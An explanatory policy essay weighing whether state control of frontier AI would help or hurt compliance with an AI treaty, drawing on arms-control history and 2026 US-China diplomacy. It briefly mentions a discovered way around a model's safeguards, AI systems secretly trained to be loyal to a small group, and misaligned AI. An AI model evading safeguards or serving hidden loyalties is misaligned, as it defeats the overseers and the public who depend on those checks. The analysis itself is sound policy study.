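# Would state control of frontier AI strengthen compliance with an AI treaty?

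## What state control, treaty compliance and deterrence mean here

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and a small number of companies in the United States and China now build it. Diplomats, researchers and some of the companies' executives have discussed limiting its development by international agreement, as states have limited nuclear tests and chemical weapons. Some people argue that an agreement would be easier to keep if governments ran frontier development themselves, because each state would have a single decision-maker, fewer developers to watch and no company to blame. Others answer that prosecutors, employees and investors scrutinize companies, and that a government project can escape scrutiny from all three. Still others would leave development with private companies and make each government answerable for what its companies do.

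### The range of state control

State control means a government's power to decide what a frontier developer trains and releases, whether or not the government owns it. The more familiar word, nationalization, blurs this. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay on policy in both capitals, treats the seizure of a company as the outer edge of a continuum and puts the weight on custody of the systems, access to them and authority over their release. The main forms run roughly from light to heavy:

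| Form | What the government can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Learn what a developer is training and how its safety tests went | President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of powerful models share test results and details of large computing clusters |
| Pre-release access | Test a model before the public can use it | The June 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary 30-day arrangement |
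| Licensing | Refuse permission to train or release | China's filing and registration rules for models come closest |
| Directed work | Order a company to do a particular job, or to put government work first | In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make General Motors build ventilators |
| Ownership | Hold shares and, with enough of them, appoint the managers | The US government has a stake in the chipmaker Intel |
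| Single national project | Run all frontier development as one programme | The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs |

The order is only rough, because ownership and control don't always go together. Reporting duties and voluntary testing leave the decision with the company, so they fall short of state control. A licence that officials can refuse is state control, even though the company keeps its shareholders and managers. A shareholding may give a government very little say. For example, the US government took its Intel shares in 2025 without a seat on the board. A state-run project, meaning frontier development that a government owns or directly commands, is at the heavy end.

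Who controls AI development is a separate question from how many projects there are, though people often confuse the two. Control can be state or private, with one project or several, and all four combinations are possible. The United States today has several private developers. For much of the twentieth century it had one dominant private telephone company, AT&T, under public regulation, and a government could license a single AI company in the same way. The Manhattan Project was a single state programme, but from 1952 the US government funded two competing nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore.

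The difference matters because some of the advantages credited to state control come from having few developers. A government that wants fewer sites to inspect could license two companies and close the rest, without taking over either. A direct chain of command does come from state control, and five state laboratories would have it as much as one would.

### What a treaty would require

An AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states that limits how frontier AI is developed or used. No such treaty is in force, so any account of its contents has to draw on proposals and older arms control agreements.

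One likely treaty term is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute appeals to treaty designers because it requires chips and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide, and because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, which brings extra duties but not a ban. The parties to a treaty would have to keep lowering their cap to hold capability constant, because as training methods improve, the same number of operations yields a more capable model.

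A stronger treaty could halt all frontier training for a set period or until some condition is met. A halt is simpler to announce than a cap, but negotiators would still have to specify whether it covers small experiments or further training of an existing model.

Either kind of limit would probably come with inspections. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for international coordination on AI. The agency's inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Cairo Review considers this a notable shift because Lehane's version of coordination could include China.

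Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Each state would declare its large data centres and its stocks of advanced chips, and the other parties would compare those declarations with satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and examine what the machines had been used for. They would usually work under managed access, a practice used under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which the host and the inspectors agree on limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. People who work on a project might also disclose a violation, which is called insider reporting.

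These methods detect different violations. A visit to a declared data centre can expose a forbidden training run there but will not reveal an undeclared one elsewhere. To find an undeclared data centre, the parties need satellites, chip records or an engineer willing to disclose it. A state considering cheating cares about the detection probability, the chance that at least one of the methods reveals the violation.

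### Deliberate and uncontrolled violations

A treaty binds states, but the organisations that train frontier AI may or may not be under a state's command. The American political scientist Robert Putnam described the general problem in a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, which treats international bargaining as a game on two levels. A leader negotiates with foreign counterparts and, at the same time, with the legislators, parties and interest groups at home whose consent the deal needs. A promise can therefore fail because the leader chooses to break it, which Putnam called voluntary defection, or because the leader wants to keep it but cannot, which he called involuntary defection.

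Putnam was mainly concerned with ratification, where a president signs an agreement and the legislature refuses to ratify it. To apply to AI, his idea must be extended to companies and agencies that do not do what the government promised they would. A violation is deliberate if the government chooses it, and uncontrolled if it happens because the government cannot make its own firms or agencies comply.

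Suppose two states agree on a compute cap. If a president orders a secret training run at a military site, that is a deliberate violation. If a company splits one large run across three rented data centres so that none shows a suspicious total, and the national regulator misses it, the violation is uncontrolled. Many cases would fall between these. A government might suspect the company and decide not to look, and a government whose secret project is discovered has a strong incentive to blame a rogue contractor. Other states would then face the problem of attribution, which means establishing who carried out the act and whether the state is legally responsible for it.

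Much of the argument over state control depends on this distinction. A government that commands its developers has fewer actors who could defy it, which should reduce uncontrolled violations. But it can also order a deliberate violation more easily, and perhaps conceal it more easily. Which effect is larger depends on which kind of violation is more likely and on what would deter a government from deliberately violating the treaty.

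### Deterrence

The basic idea of deterrence is that a would-be violator compares what it stands to gain with the chance that someone will find out and the penalty it would then face. If the expected penalty outweighs the gain, it complies, even without any goodwill towards the treaty.

With frontier AI, the gain from a violation may look very large. Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A leader who believes that will accept a considerable risk of exposure. Discovery a year late may also do the violator little harm if the forbidden model already exists and has served its purpose. A heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of discovery only if the violator expects somebody to impose it.

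Companies and governments also face different consequences for violations. A company can lose a court case, and its managers can go to prison. It can also suffer a market penalty, meaning the loss of customers, investors, insurance or share value once its misconduct becomes known. A government mainly fears that the other parties will resume their own programmes, impose sanctions or stop trusting its word.

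The threat of sanctions can directly discourage a government from deliberately violating the treaty. It reduces uncontrolled violations only indirectly, by giving the government a reason to police its companies more strictly, and this helps only if the government is able to do so.

### The United States and China in late 2026

American frontier developers are still private companies and make the largest decisions about their own work. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman scaled back his company's development the same month, as ABC News reported.

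Government leverage has nevertheless grown. Early in the year, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two uses that the company would not allow for its model Claude: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who sets the boundary between safe use and strategically necessary use. In June, the administration issued an executive order after withdrawing an earlier version in late May. The order does not require licensing or preclearance, but developers can voluntarily let the government examine a model for 30 days before release, under classified testing and confidentiality protections. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access anyway, so participation may not be fully voluntary in practice.

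The dispute over Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, went further. The government directed a temporary restriction on access to the model, saying that it had learned of a way around the safeguards. Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, had reportedly alerted officials. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision because there was no settled procedure for who should make it. Washington thus temporarily exercised state control in the strict sense over one model, without owning a share in its developer.

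Trump also spoke in early June of public equity stakes in the leading AI companies, for which Intel is a precedent, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" around superintelligence. The Cairo Review predicts that government control would grow in stages rather than through a sudden takeover. Mandatory reporting would come first, then government permission for certain training runs and releases, then classified work in secure facilities, with outright nationalization reserved for a crisis. This is one analyst's forecast, but events up to mid-2026 fit its early steps.

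China reaches a similar result by different means. Its leading developers are private or partly private, and the government steers them through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, procurement, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned enterprises. These tools give Beijing less need to own the companies. Nationalization also carries a risk, because frontier work depends on elite engineers, open research networks and commercial customers, and a nationalized company could lose its best people and fall behind. The Cairo Review calls this a paradox of control, because Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can but cannot compel frontier performance. The evidence is largely official policy language, which is a better guide to what Chinese planners want in ordinary times than to what they would order in an emergency.

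Neither country has a state-run project that builds its leading models. If a treaty came into force tomorrow, both governments would have to comply with it largely through companies that they influence to different degrees.

### The 2026 summits

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026, and AI rose on the agenda each time. The May visit to Beijing was the first by a US president in nine years, and Fudan University (2026) credited it with giving AI talks a more pragmatic framework. But DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the newly announced channels for dialogue as uncertain.

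According to China's commerce ministry, the US and China held a first official exchange on AI in September, during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Expectations for the Washington summit later that month were low. Trump said beforehand that both countries wanted to leave AI as it was, adding "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Prosecutors at the Department of Justice (DOJ) can take a company to court, but they would be in a far weaker position against a project that the president himself ran.

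The summit produced two commitments on AI but no treaty. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs of any kind.

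On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump said afterwards that both leaders favoured minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

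Treasury Secretary Bessent afterwards described a more definite agreement between the two presidents, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), does not mention that pledge. It reports a much vaguer call from Xi for closer communication to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account describes the incident channel as operating.

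Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the military pledge would be easier to keep than a compute cap. It concerns the conduct of armed forces that both presidents already command, so a breach would most likely be deliberate. A cap would regulate the daily work of private developers, where uncontrolled violations are possible too. The incident channel already has a smaller version of this problem, since a government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows about. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

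## The case that state control makes compliance easier

Few people have argued at length that governments should run frontier AI so that a treaty will hold. The Americans who called for public ownership of AI companies in 2026 put other reasons first. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June to give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, cites threats to jobs, privacy and mental health, and in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* he asks who will control the technology and who will benefit from it. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) would go further than Sanders, but it also starts from jobs and ownership. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes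 turning the companies into national laboratories if they fail financially.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) comes closer to the language of arms control by calling AI a weapon of mass destruction, but Ackerman's main complaint is that a few oligarchs control it. Adam Thierer, who opposes all such plans, lists the usual grounds for central control of a powerful technology in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The list includes safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing, but not compliance with an international agreement.

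In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take over frontier AI in something like a new Manhattan Project. He thought an early safety treaty was fanciful because a state could break out of it too quickly, and he wanted the United States to win a clear lead before offering China terms.

The argument that state control makes treaty compliance easier has to be pieced together from writers who were mostly arguing for something else. Some of its steps come from their work, and others are reconstructions.

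### Delivering what the government signed

Suppose a US president signs a treaty capping training compute and intends to comply. Congress may have to pass a law, and a regulator then has to write detailed rules, before companies know what they must do. The companies will lobby over both. A company that thinks a rule is unlawful can sue, and a judge may suspend the rule during the case. If a developer exceeds the cap in the meantime, the United States violates the treaty even though the president meant to comply.

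A state-run project would shorten this process. The president would instruct the agency head, who would instruct the project's managers, and the limit would become an operating order. The managers would be officials whom the president or the agency head could replace. They would have no shareholders to answer to and little prospect of suing their own employer over limits on computing power. Fewer violations should then come from refusal or delay. This argument is a reconstruction, since none of the advocates of nationalization sets it out, but it follows directly from Putnam's idea of involuntary defection.

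The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows the kind of bargaining that state control would avoid. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* reports that officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms of service, and eventually designated it a supply chain risk. It remained unclear how the Act could have applied. The example is imperfect because the government wanted the company to loosen its restrictions, whereas a treaty would require tighter ones. Still, even with a great deal of leverage, the government could not simply order the company to change its terms.

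In the US, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a state monopoly under an Atomic Energy Commission and allowed later treaties to override the Act. Any provision of the Act or action of the Commission would lose its force to the extent that it conflicted with a treaty later approved by the Senate or an international agreement later approved by Congress. The Commission also had to give maximum effect to the policies in such an agreement. If the law founding an AI project had a similar clause, the president would not have to go back to Congress to change the project's mandate.

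All this assumes a government that wants to comply and already controls the companies. Taking them over would involve legislation, compensation and probably years of litigation, so a state that began only after signing would face the same delays when it already needed to comply. Someone would also have to make sure that the agency obeyed, since a large laboratory can resist its political superiors without going to court. Whether other states would find such a government's promises more credible is a separate question.

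### Fewer developers

Any organisation that can train a frontier model could violate the treaty. Each has its own managers and commercial pressures, and might exceed the limit through carelessness or because it suspects that a competitor already has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each developer has an independent 5% chance per year of violating the treaty against its government's wishes. With six developers, the chance of at least one violation in a year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, compared with 5% for a single developer. A single project would also have no domestic rival, which removes one reason to cheat.

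Barnett and Scher (2025) make a brief version of this argument in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause a catastrophe unless governments restrict it. In one of their four scenarios, a "US National Project", Washington takes increasingly direct control of AI development and races to get ahead of all other countries. They write that if this project centralized development, later efforts to slow or halt AI progress within the United States might be simpler, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate.

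They also suggest that a national project's leaders could redirect it towards designing the technology needed to enforce a halt if they decided that racing was too dangerous. Export controls on chips, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and secrecy about training methods all help a government stay ahead, and would also help it stop others from developing AI.

Barnett and Scher's section on this pivot consists mostly of research questions. They ask what warning signs should persuade the project's leaders that their strategy is unsafe, who should have the authority to change course, and what chain of command should detect danger and respond to it. They also ask how one country's project could persuade the others to stop. The small number of projects might carry over, so that only those few would have to stop. A halt might also need a "verification megaproject"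 to check compliance around the world. The people in charge would need a reason to go along with it, because a halt might require them to give up their power.

Barnett and Scher oppose the national project. They think it is unlikely to achieve its goals and carries high risks of war, of losing control of AI and of locking in a harmful political order. They expect it to alarm other countries and perhaps push China into racing or sabotage. They would prefer governments to build the capacity for an international halt without racing first, which is their main difference with Aschenbrenner. So in their remark about fewer developers, they concede what would be easier after centralization, but they do not offer it as a reason to centralize.

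A similar argument applies to the number of countries. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitoring is politically easier if AI chips are concentrated in a few countries, for example through export controls, because fewer governments then have to take part.

The arithmetic above works only if the remaining developer is no more likely to violate the treaty than each of the six was before, and if the other five stop developing frontier AI. Their engineers and chips would still exist, and some of the engineers might regroup abroad or under another name. Even if both conditions hold, licensing a single private company would bring the same advantage.

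### Reserving dangerous work to one authority

The most carefully reasoned support for a monopoly dates from 1946. That January, the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study how to control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, published that March, the consultants (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) first considered the obvious plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise, and unanimously rejected it.

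Peaceful and military nuclear programmes are nearly identical for much of their course. Both need mined uranium, and both may need plants to enrich it or reactors to turn some of it into plutonium. A ban on bombs alone would leave the mines and reactors lawful, so inspectors would have to find out what the operators meant to do with the product. Guarding one type of enrichment plant against diversion would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual employees as well as accounts and instruments. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a motive to start its own secret programme.

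Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed banning countries and their citizens from mining or refining uranium, enriching it, running reactors that make plutonium, or researching atomic explosives. An international Atomic Development Authority would do all of this work instead. Any uranium mine opened by someone else would then be a violation in itself, whatever its owner said it was for. The consultants called this a "red light", and other countries would not have to wait for proof that somebody intended to build a bomb. Their report, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, argues that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to establish that a lawful one is breaking the rules.

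The physics of the time made control easier. Uranium was indispensable, and rich deposits of it existed in relatively few places, so the authority could begin its control at the mine. A state that wanted a useful number of bombs would also need many large and unusual installations, and it might hide one but could hardly hide them all. The consultants left safer activities, such as medical tracers and small research reactors, to countries and private organisations, so the authority had less to watch.

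An AI treaty could use the same device by reserving all training runs above some size to a single authority. Inspectors who found a large run anywhere else could treat it as a violation without establishing what the model was for. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which a group of mostly Western countries would set up a joint project and ban all frontier training outside it. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly so that it can slow down, or pause for a few months, when progress becomes dangerously fast.

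Forethought also plans for the possibility that the strongest member cheats. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would require a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to seize the project after it succeeded.

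### From an international monopoly to a national one

A state-run project would have no foreign partners with such a switch. Barnard and colleagues wanted international ownership because they thought competing national programmes were the source of the danger. They believed inspection alone could not protect the countries that complied if governments, or private organisations under their control, could produce the material for bombs. By that standard, an American AI project and a Chinese one would reproduce the problem that Barnard and colleagues were trying to solve.

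The United States presented a plan based on their work to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union declined to endorse it in December. By then Congress had created a national monopoly. Under the 1946 Act, only the Atomic Energy Commission could legally own a plant capable of producing enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. All such material became the Commission's property, including any that a private laboratory lawfully made during research. People even needed a licence to transfer mined uranium ore, unless the quantity was trivial.

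Part of the earlier argument applies to this arrangement. An official who found a private enrichment plant in the United States did not have to prove that its owners were planning a weapon, because they had no right to run the plant. If Congress gave a state-run AI project the sole right to train models above a certain size, officials could treat any large private training run the same way, which would make uncontrolled violations easier to recognize. Foreign governments would also benefit, because a large training run outside the project's declared sites would be suspicious regardless of who was behind it.

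Inside the declared sites, a large training run is not in itself evidence of a violation, because the state may lawfully train large models there. Foreign inspectors still have to determine whether a particular run stays below the cap. A complete halt would remove this difficulty, but also most of the advantage of a monopoly, because every frontier training run would then be illegal no matter who owned the computers.

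The comparison also holds only if AI has an equivalent of uranium. Advanced chips are the best candidate, because only a few companies can make them. However, many modest data centres may be able to train one model together, and Scher and Thiergart expect a state evading a ban on large training runs to spread the work out this way. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

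### No company to blame

A state monopoly would also make it harder for a government to claim ignorance when a violation is discovered. This argument is again a reconstruction. Suppose Chinese intelligence finds evidence of an American training run above the cap. If a private company carried it out, the White House can say it knew nothing, promise an investigation and ask for patience. The White House may well be telling the truth, and Beijing cannot easily check. Beijing also has a reason to hold back, since punishing a government that was itself deceived could destroy a treaty both sides want to keep. A president who foresees that hesitation might let a favoured company exceed the cap.

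If a state-run project is the only one allowed to train large models, the government cannot plausibly blame a private company for a violation. The training run took place on the project's computers, and the project's managers answer to the president. Other states can therefore respond sooner and with more confidence. Suppose they would punish only half of the violations they discover when a private company is involved, because they are unsure whom to blame, but nearly all of them when the state project is responsible. State control would then almost double the expected penalty for a deliberate violation, even with the same probability of detection.

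The 1946 Act made the president responsible for decisions about atomic bomb production. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. The president also had to decide each year how much bomb material the Commission's plants would produce. An AI project under the same rule would leave a record of who had approved its largest runs.

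The argument holds only if other governments can tell that the computers belonged to the project and refuse to let the state blame someone else. Even a state monopoly could try to blame a contractor. Companies could operate the Commission's plants under contract, for example, but the Commission would have struggled to plead ignorance, because the contracts had to require reports and frequent inspections, and the contractor needed permission before passing work to anyone else. A government could also blame a disobedient general or laboratory director. International law has its own rules on when the conduct of an official, a contractor or a private company counts as the conduct of the state.

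### Officials inside the project

An outside regulator depends heavily on what a company reports, and may learn of a training run only after it has finished. Officials running a state project approve its budget and allocate its chips, so they should know about a large run before it begins. They can also cancel it without going to court. If the treaty sets a cap, they can check each proposed run against it at the planning stage, when stopping a run wastes the least money.

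Barnard and colleagues similarly argued that a body controlling nuclear work had to understand it as thoroughly as the people doing it, because inspectors cannot search intelligently for a factory without knowing the principle behind its design. They expected a body that only policed others to fall behind the science. It would also struggle to recruit, because good scientists would not want to spend their careers auditing others for evidence of bad faith.

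The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that the Atomic Development Authority do research and run plants itself. Its scientists would visit national laboratories both as fellow researchers and as inspectors. The authority could also choose production methods and plant layouts that would expose any diversion of material. It might leave some uranium deposits in the ground because they would be too difficult to audit.

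The managers of a state AI project could design it with the treaty in mind. They could keep a complete record of what every chip had done, so that inspectors could later confirm that the unexplained hours of computing were too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A private developer could keep the same record, but the government would first have to make it do so.

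Partial ownership might provide some of the same access. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders's plan would give the federal government voting shares and equal board seats in the leading AI companies, with the power to block decisions it considered harmful. The government's directors could block a training run that exceeded a treaty limit if managers brought it to the board. But they would have less control than officials who ran the project day to day, because they would depend on managers for information.

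Officials who can see and stop a forbidden run will help the treaty only if they want to stop it or have orders to. The staff of the Atomic Development Authority would have worked for an international body, so the countries they watched could not have told them to ignore violations. Officials in a national project would answer to the government that signed the treaty, and if that government decided to violate it, they would carry out the violation.

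## The case that state control makes violation easier

An AI treaty would leave much of its enforcement to the governments that sign it. Foreign inspectors could visit declared sites, but each government would have to investigate suspicious training runs on its own territory and punish anyone who exceeded the treaty's limit. When a private company does the training, the government investigates a separate organisation, but in a state-run project it would have to investigate itself, and the president who would have to order the investigation may have ordered the training run. Opponents conclude that state control would make deliberate violations easier to commit and harder to expose. Most of them write about concentrated power, biased regulators or arms races, so applying their arguments to a treaty again takes some reconstruction.

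### A government that polices itself

*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) describes a mild form of the problem, in which a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns. The paper criticizes plans for the US government to take shares in AI companies, and was written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes state ownership in general. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* gives the example of General Motors, which faced political lobbying over dealership and plant closures after the Treasury became its controlling shareholder in the bailout of 2008 and 2009. This example shows politics entering business decisions, but it doesn't show a regulator overlooking a violation.

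A government that ran frontier AI itself would have more at stake than a company's share price. It would probably have set up the project for military or economic advantage, and enforcing a compute cap would mean giving up some of that advantage. Scher and Thiergart design their verification methods against states that spend billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on defeating the inspections, and they want those methods to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. State control would give a government that might cheat direct command of the country's best engineers and computers.

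When developers are private, a government that wants to cheat on the treaty needs a company's help. The company's executives can refuse, go to court or at least demand written legal authority. Anthropic, for example, refused to allow the Pentagon two uses of Claude despite heavy pressure. Another company might have agreed, but its lawyers and directors would still have learned of the plan. In a state-run project, the president could replace an official who refused, and could use the chain of command to break a treaty limit as easily as to impose one.

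This objection applies much less to violations the government does not control, because a government that wants to keep the treaty has good reason to watch its own project closely.

### Prosecutors, insiders and markets

AI companies now face pressure from prosecutors, their own employees and the market. None of these pressures is sure to stop a determined company, but they all come from people it does not control.

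Violations would be harder to prosecute under state control. Congress could make it a crime to exceed the cap, and the Department of Justice could then charge a private company and its executives. But if the president had approved a forbidden run by a state project, the case would fall to federal prosecutors, who answer to an attorney general the president can dismiss. The president could also pardon anyone they convicted. A fine on the project would only move public money from one account to another. Congress could still hold hearings and cut off funds, but it cannot prosecute anyone, and it would first have to find out about the run.

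Insider reporting depends on having someone outside the organization to tell. A company engineer can take evidence to a regulator who has power over the company and no reason to protect it. An engineer in a state-run project would probably need a security clearance, and could be imprisoned for giving classified evidence to a journalist or a foreign inspector. The lawful options would mostly be to report to more senior officials in the same government.

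*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make those channels work, but takes no position on whether the US should have such a project. Staff could raise safety concerns through a formal dissent process that has to resolve the complaint, and a surrogate could argue for them so that they stay anonymous. Existing US law protects some disclosures about a "substantial and specific danger", and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests extending this protection to anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Technical teams would report dangerous capabilities to a board, senior executive branch officials and internal auditors.

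Reporting a problem to the leaders would help when they do not yet know about it, but an engineer who discovered that the president had ordered a forbidden run would be reporting it to people who might already know. The board is the most promising part of the plan for a treaty, because Congress would give it legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. Barnett and Scher also ask what could make a national project keep its commitments, and suggest whistleblowers and outside verification. They list an international whistleblower programme as a way to see into other countries' projects. Such a programme would give an insider somebody outside the government to tell, but only if the government exempted these reports from its secrecy laws.

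Customers and investors can penalize a developer for violating a treaty only if they can leave. A state-run project would get its money from the legislature and would have no share price. If it were the country's only frontier developer, domestic customers who disapproved of a violation would have no comparable product to buy.

### Fewer experts outside the project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single project for the US and its allies with several competing ones. They argue that a merger would weaken outside scrutiny because fewer people would have both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Competing developers have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than their rivals.

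The same scrutiny could help to enforce a treaty. Engineers at one company might notice that a competitor's new model was too capable for the amount of computing it had declared. In a single project, the engineers from both companies would be colleagues and would have much less to gain from speaking up. Hadshar and Davidson are more worried about a coup, in which a small group secretly trains an AI system to be loyal to it. But a hidden treaty violation, like a hidden loyalty, is less likely to be exposed when few outsiders could recognize it.

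Companies other than competitors can also raise an alarm, as Amazon Web Services reportedly did over Fable 5. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" because developers depend on a handful of them for computing and security monitoring. A state-run project with its own data centres would have no such supplier monitoring it.

A government could try to replace these outside checks with rules. Forethought suggests limiting a single project to the initial training and safety testing of models, and letting many private companies adapt them and sell access. Other rules could bar the project from political lobbying or investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be "easier to go back on" than competition, because they would be a matter of policy rather than of the project's survival. They have not seen a convincing answer to what would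 stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules. American policy on AI has already changed quickly. In January 2025, the next administration revoked President Biden's 2023 reporting order.

A private monopoly would also have no domestic competitors to watch it, while two state laboratories could watch each other. But both state laboratories would answer to the same president, and neither could lose its customers to a foreign company.

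Hadshar and Davidson call their work a rough research note and say it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They think how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. They say they could be wrong if, for instance, someone designs checks that hold or regulators fail to restrain competing companies. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in return for less competition between companies.

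### How a takeover would look to a rival

State control could also weaken or prevent a treaty by alarming the other side. According to The Cairo Review, the biggest danger is that the US and China each interpret the other's partial controls as militarization. Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. Chinese analysts take this, together with the Pentagon dispute, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. American analysts often treat Chinese AI companies as effectively nationalized, although The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry.

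Both sides are reacting to measures well short of a takeover, and an open takeover would presumably alarm them more. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that believing a rival is months from AGI can be destabilizing, because governments will act on rumours. A takeover would be far stronger evidence than a rumour that a rival was close.

Many of these writers have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that destabilizing AI projects could raise the odds of war between great powers. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because it "assumes that rivals will acquiesce" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain in *The Manhattan Trap* why rivals might not acquiesce. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent,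 that country would see a rival's project as a threat to its survival. It might attack the rival's data centres with cyber operations or conventional weapons before the project succeeded, hoping to keep the war limited.

Barnett and Scher list war among seven ways a US national project could fail. Their examples include Russia threatening a nuclear attack and the US and China sabotaging each other's AI work. They rate the risk of war as high under a national project and medium if development stays with lightly regulated companies. These ratings are their own judgements. No government has yet taken over a frontier developer, so there is no direct evidence of how rivals would respond.

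Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustrative scoring, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If Beijing thinks Washington will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to Beijing on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a state takeover would have to destroy nearly all of Beijing's trust to change its choice.

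If racing alone looks more attractive, with a value of 9 instead of 2, Beijing should hold back only if p is above 50%. A takeover that lowered Beijing's estimate of p from 60% to 40% would then lead it to race, even though its goals had not changed. If the value were above 10, racing would be the better choice however much Beijing trusted Washington. Katzke and Futerman think the true value is low, because even the winner would risk war, loss of control over the AI and the end of its own democracy. A leader who believes that winning the AI race would bring total dominance may disagree.

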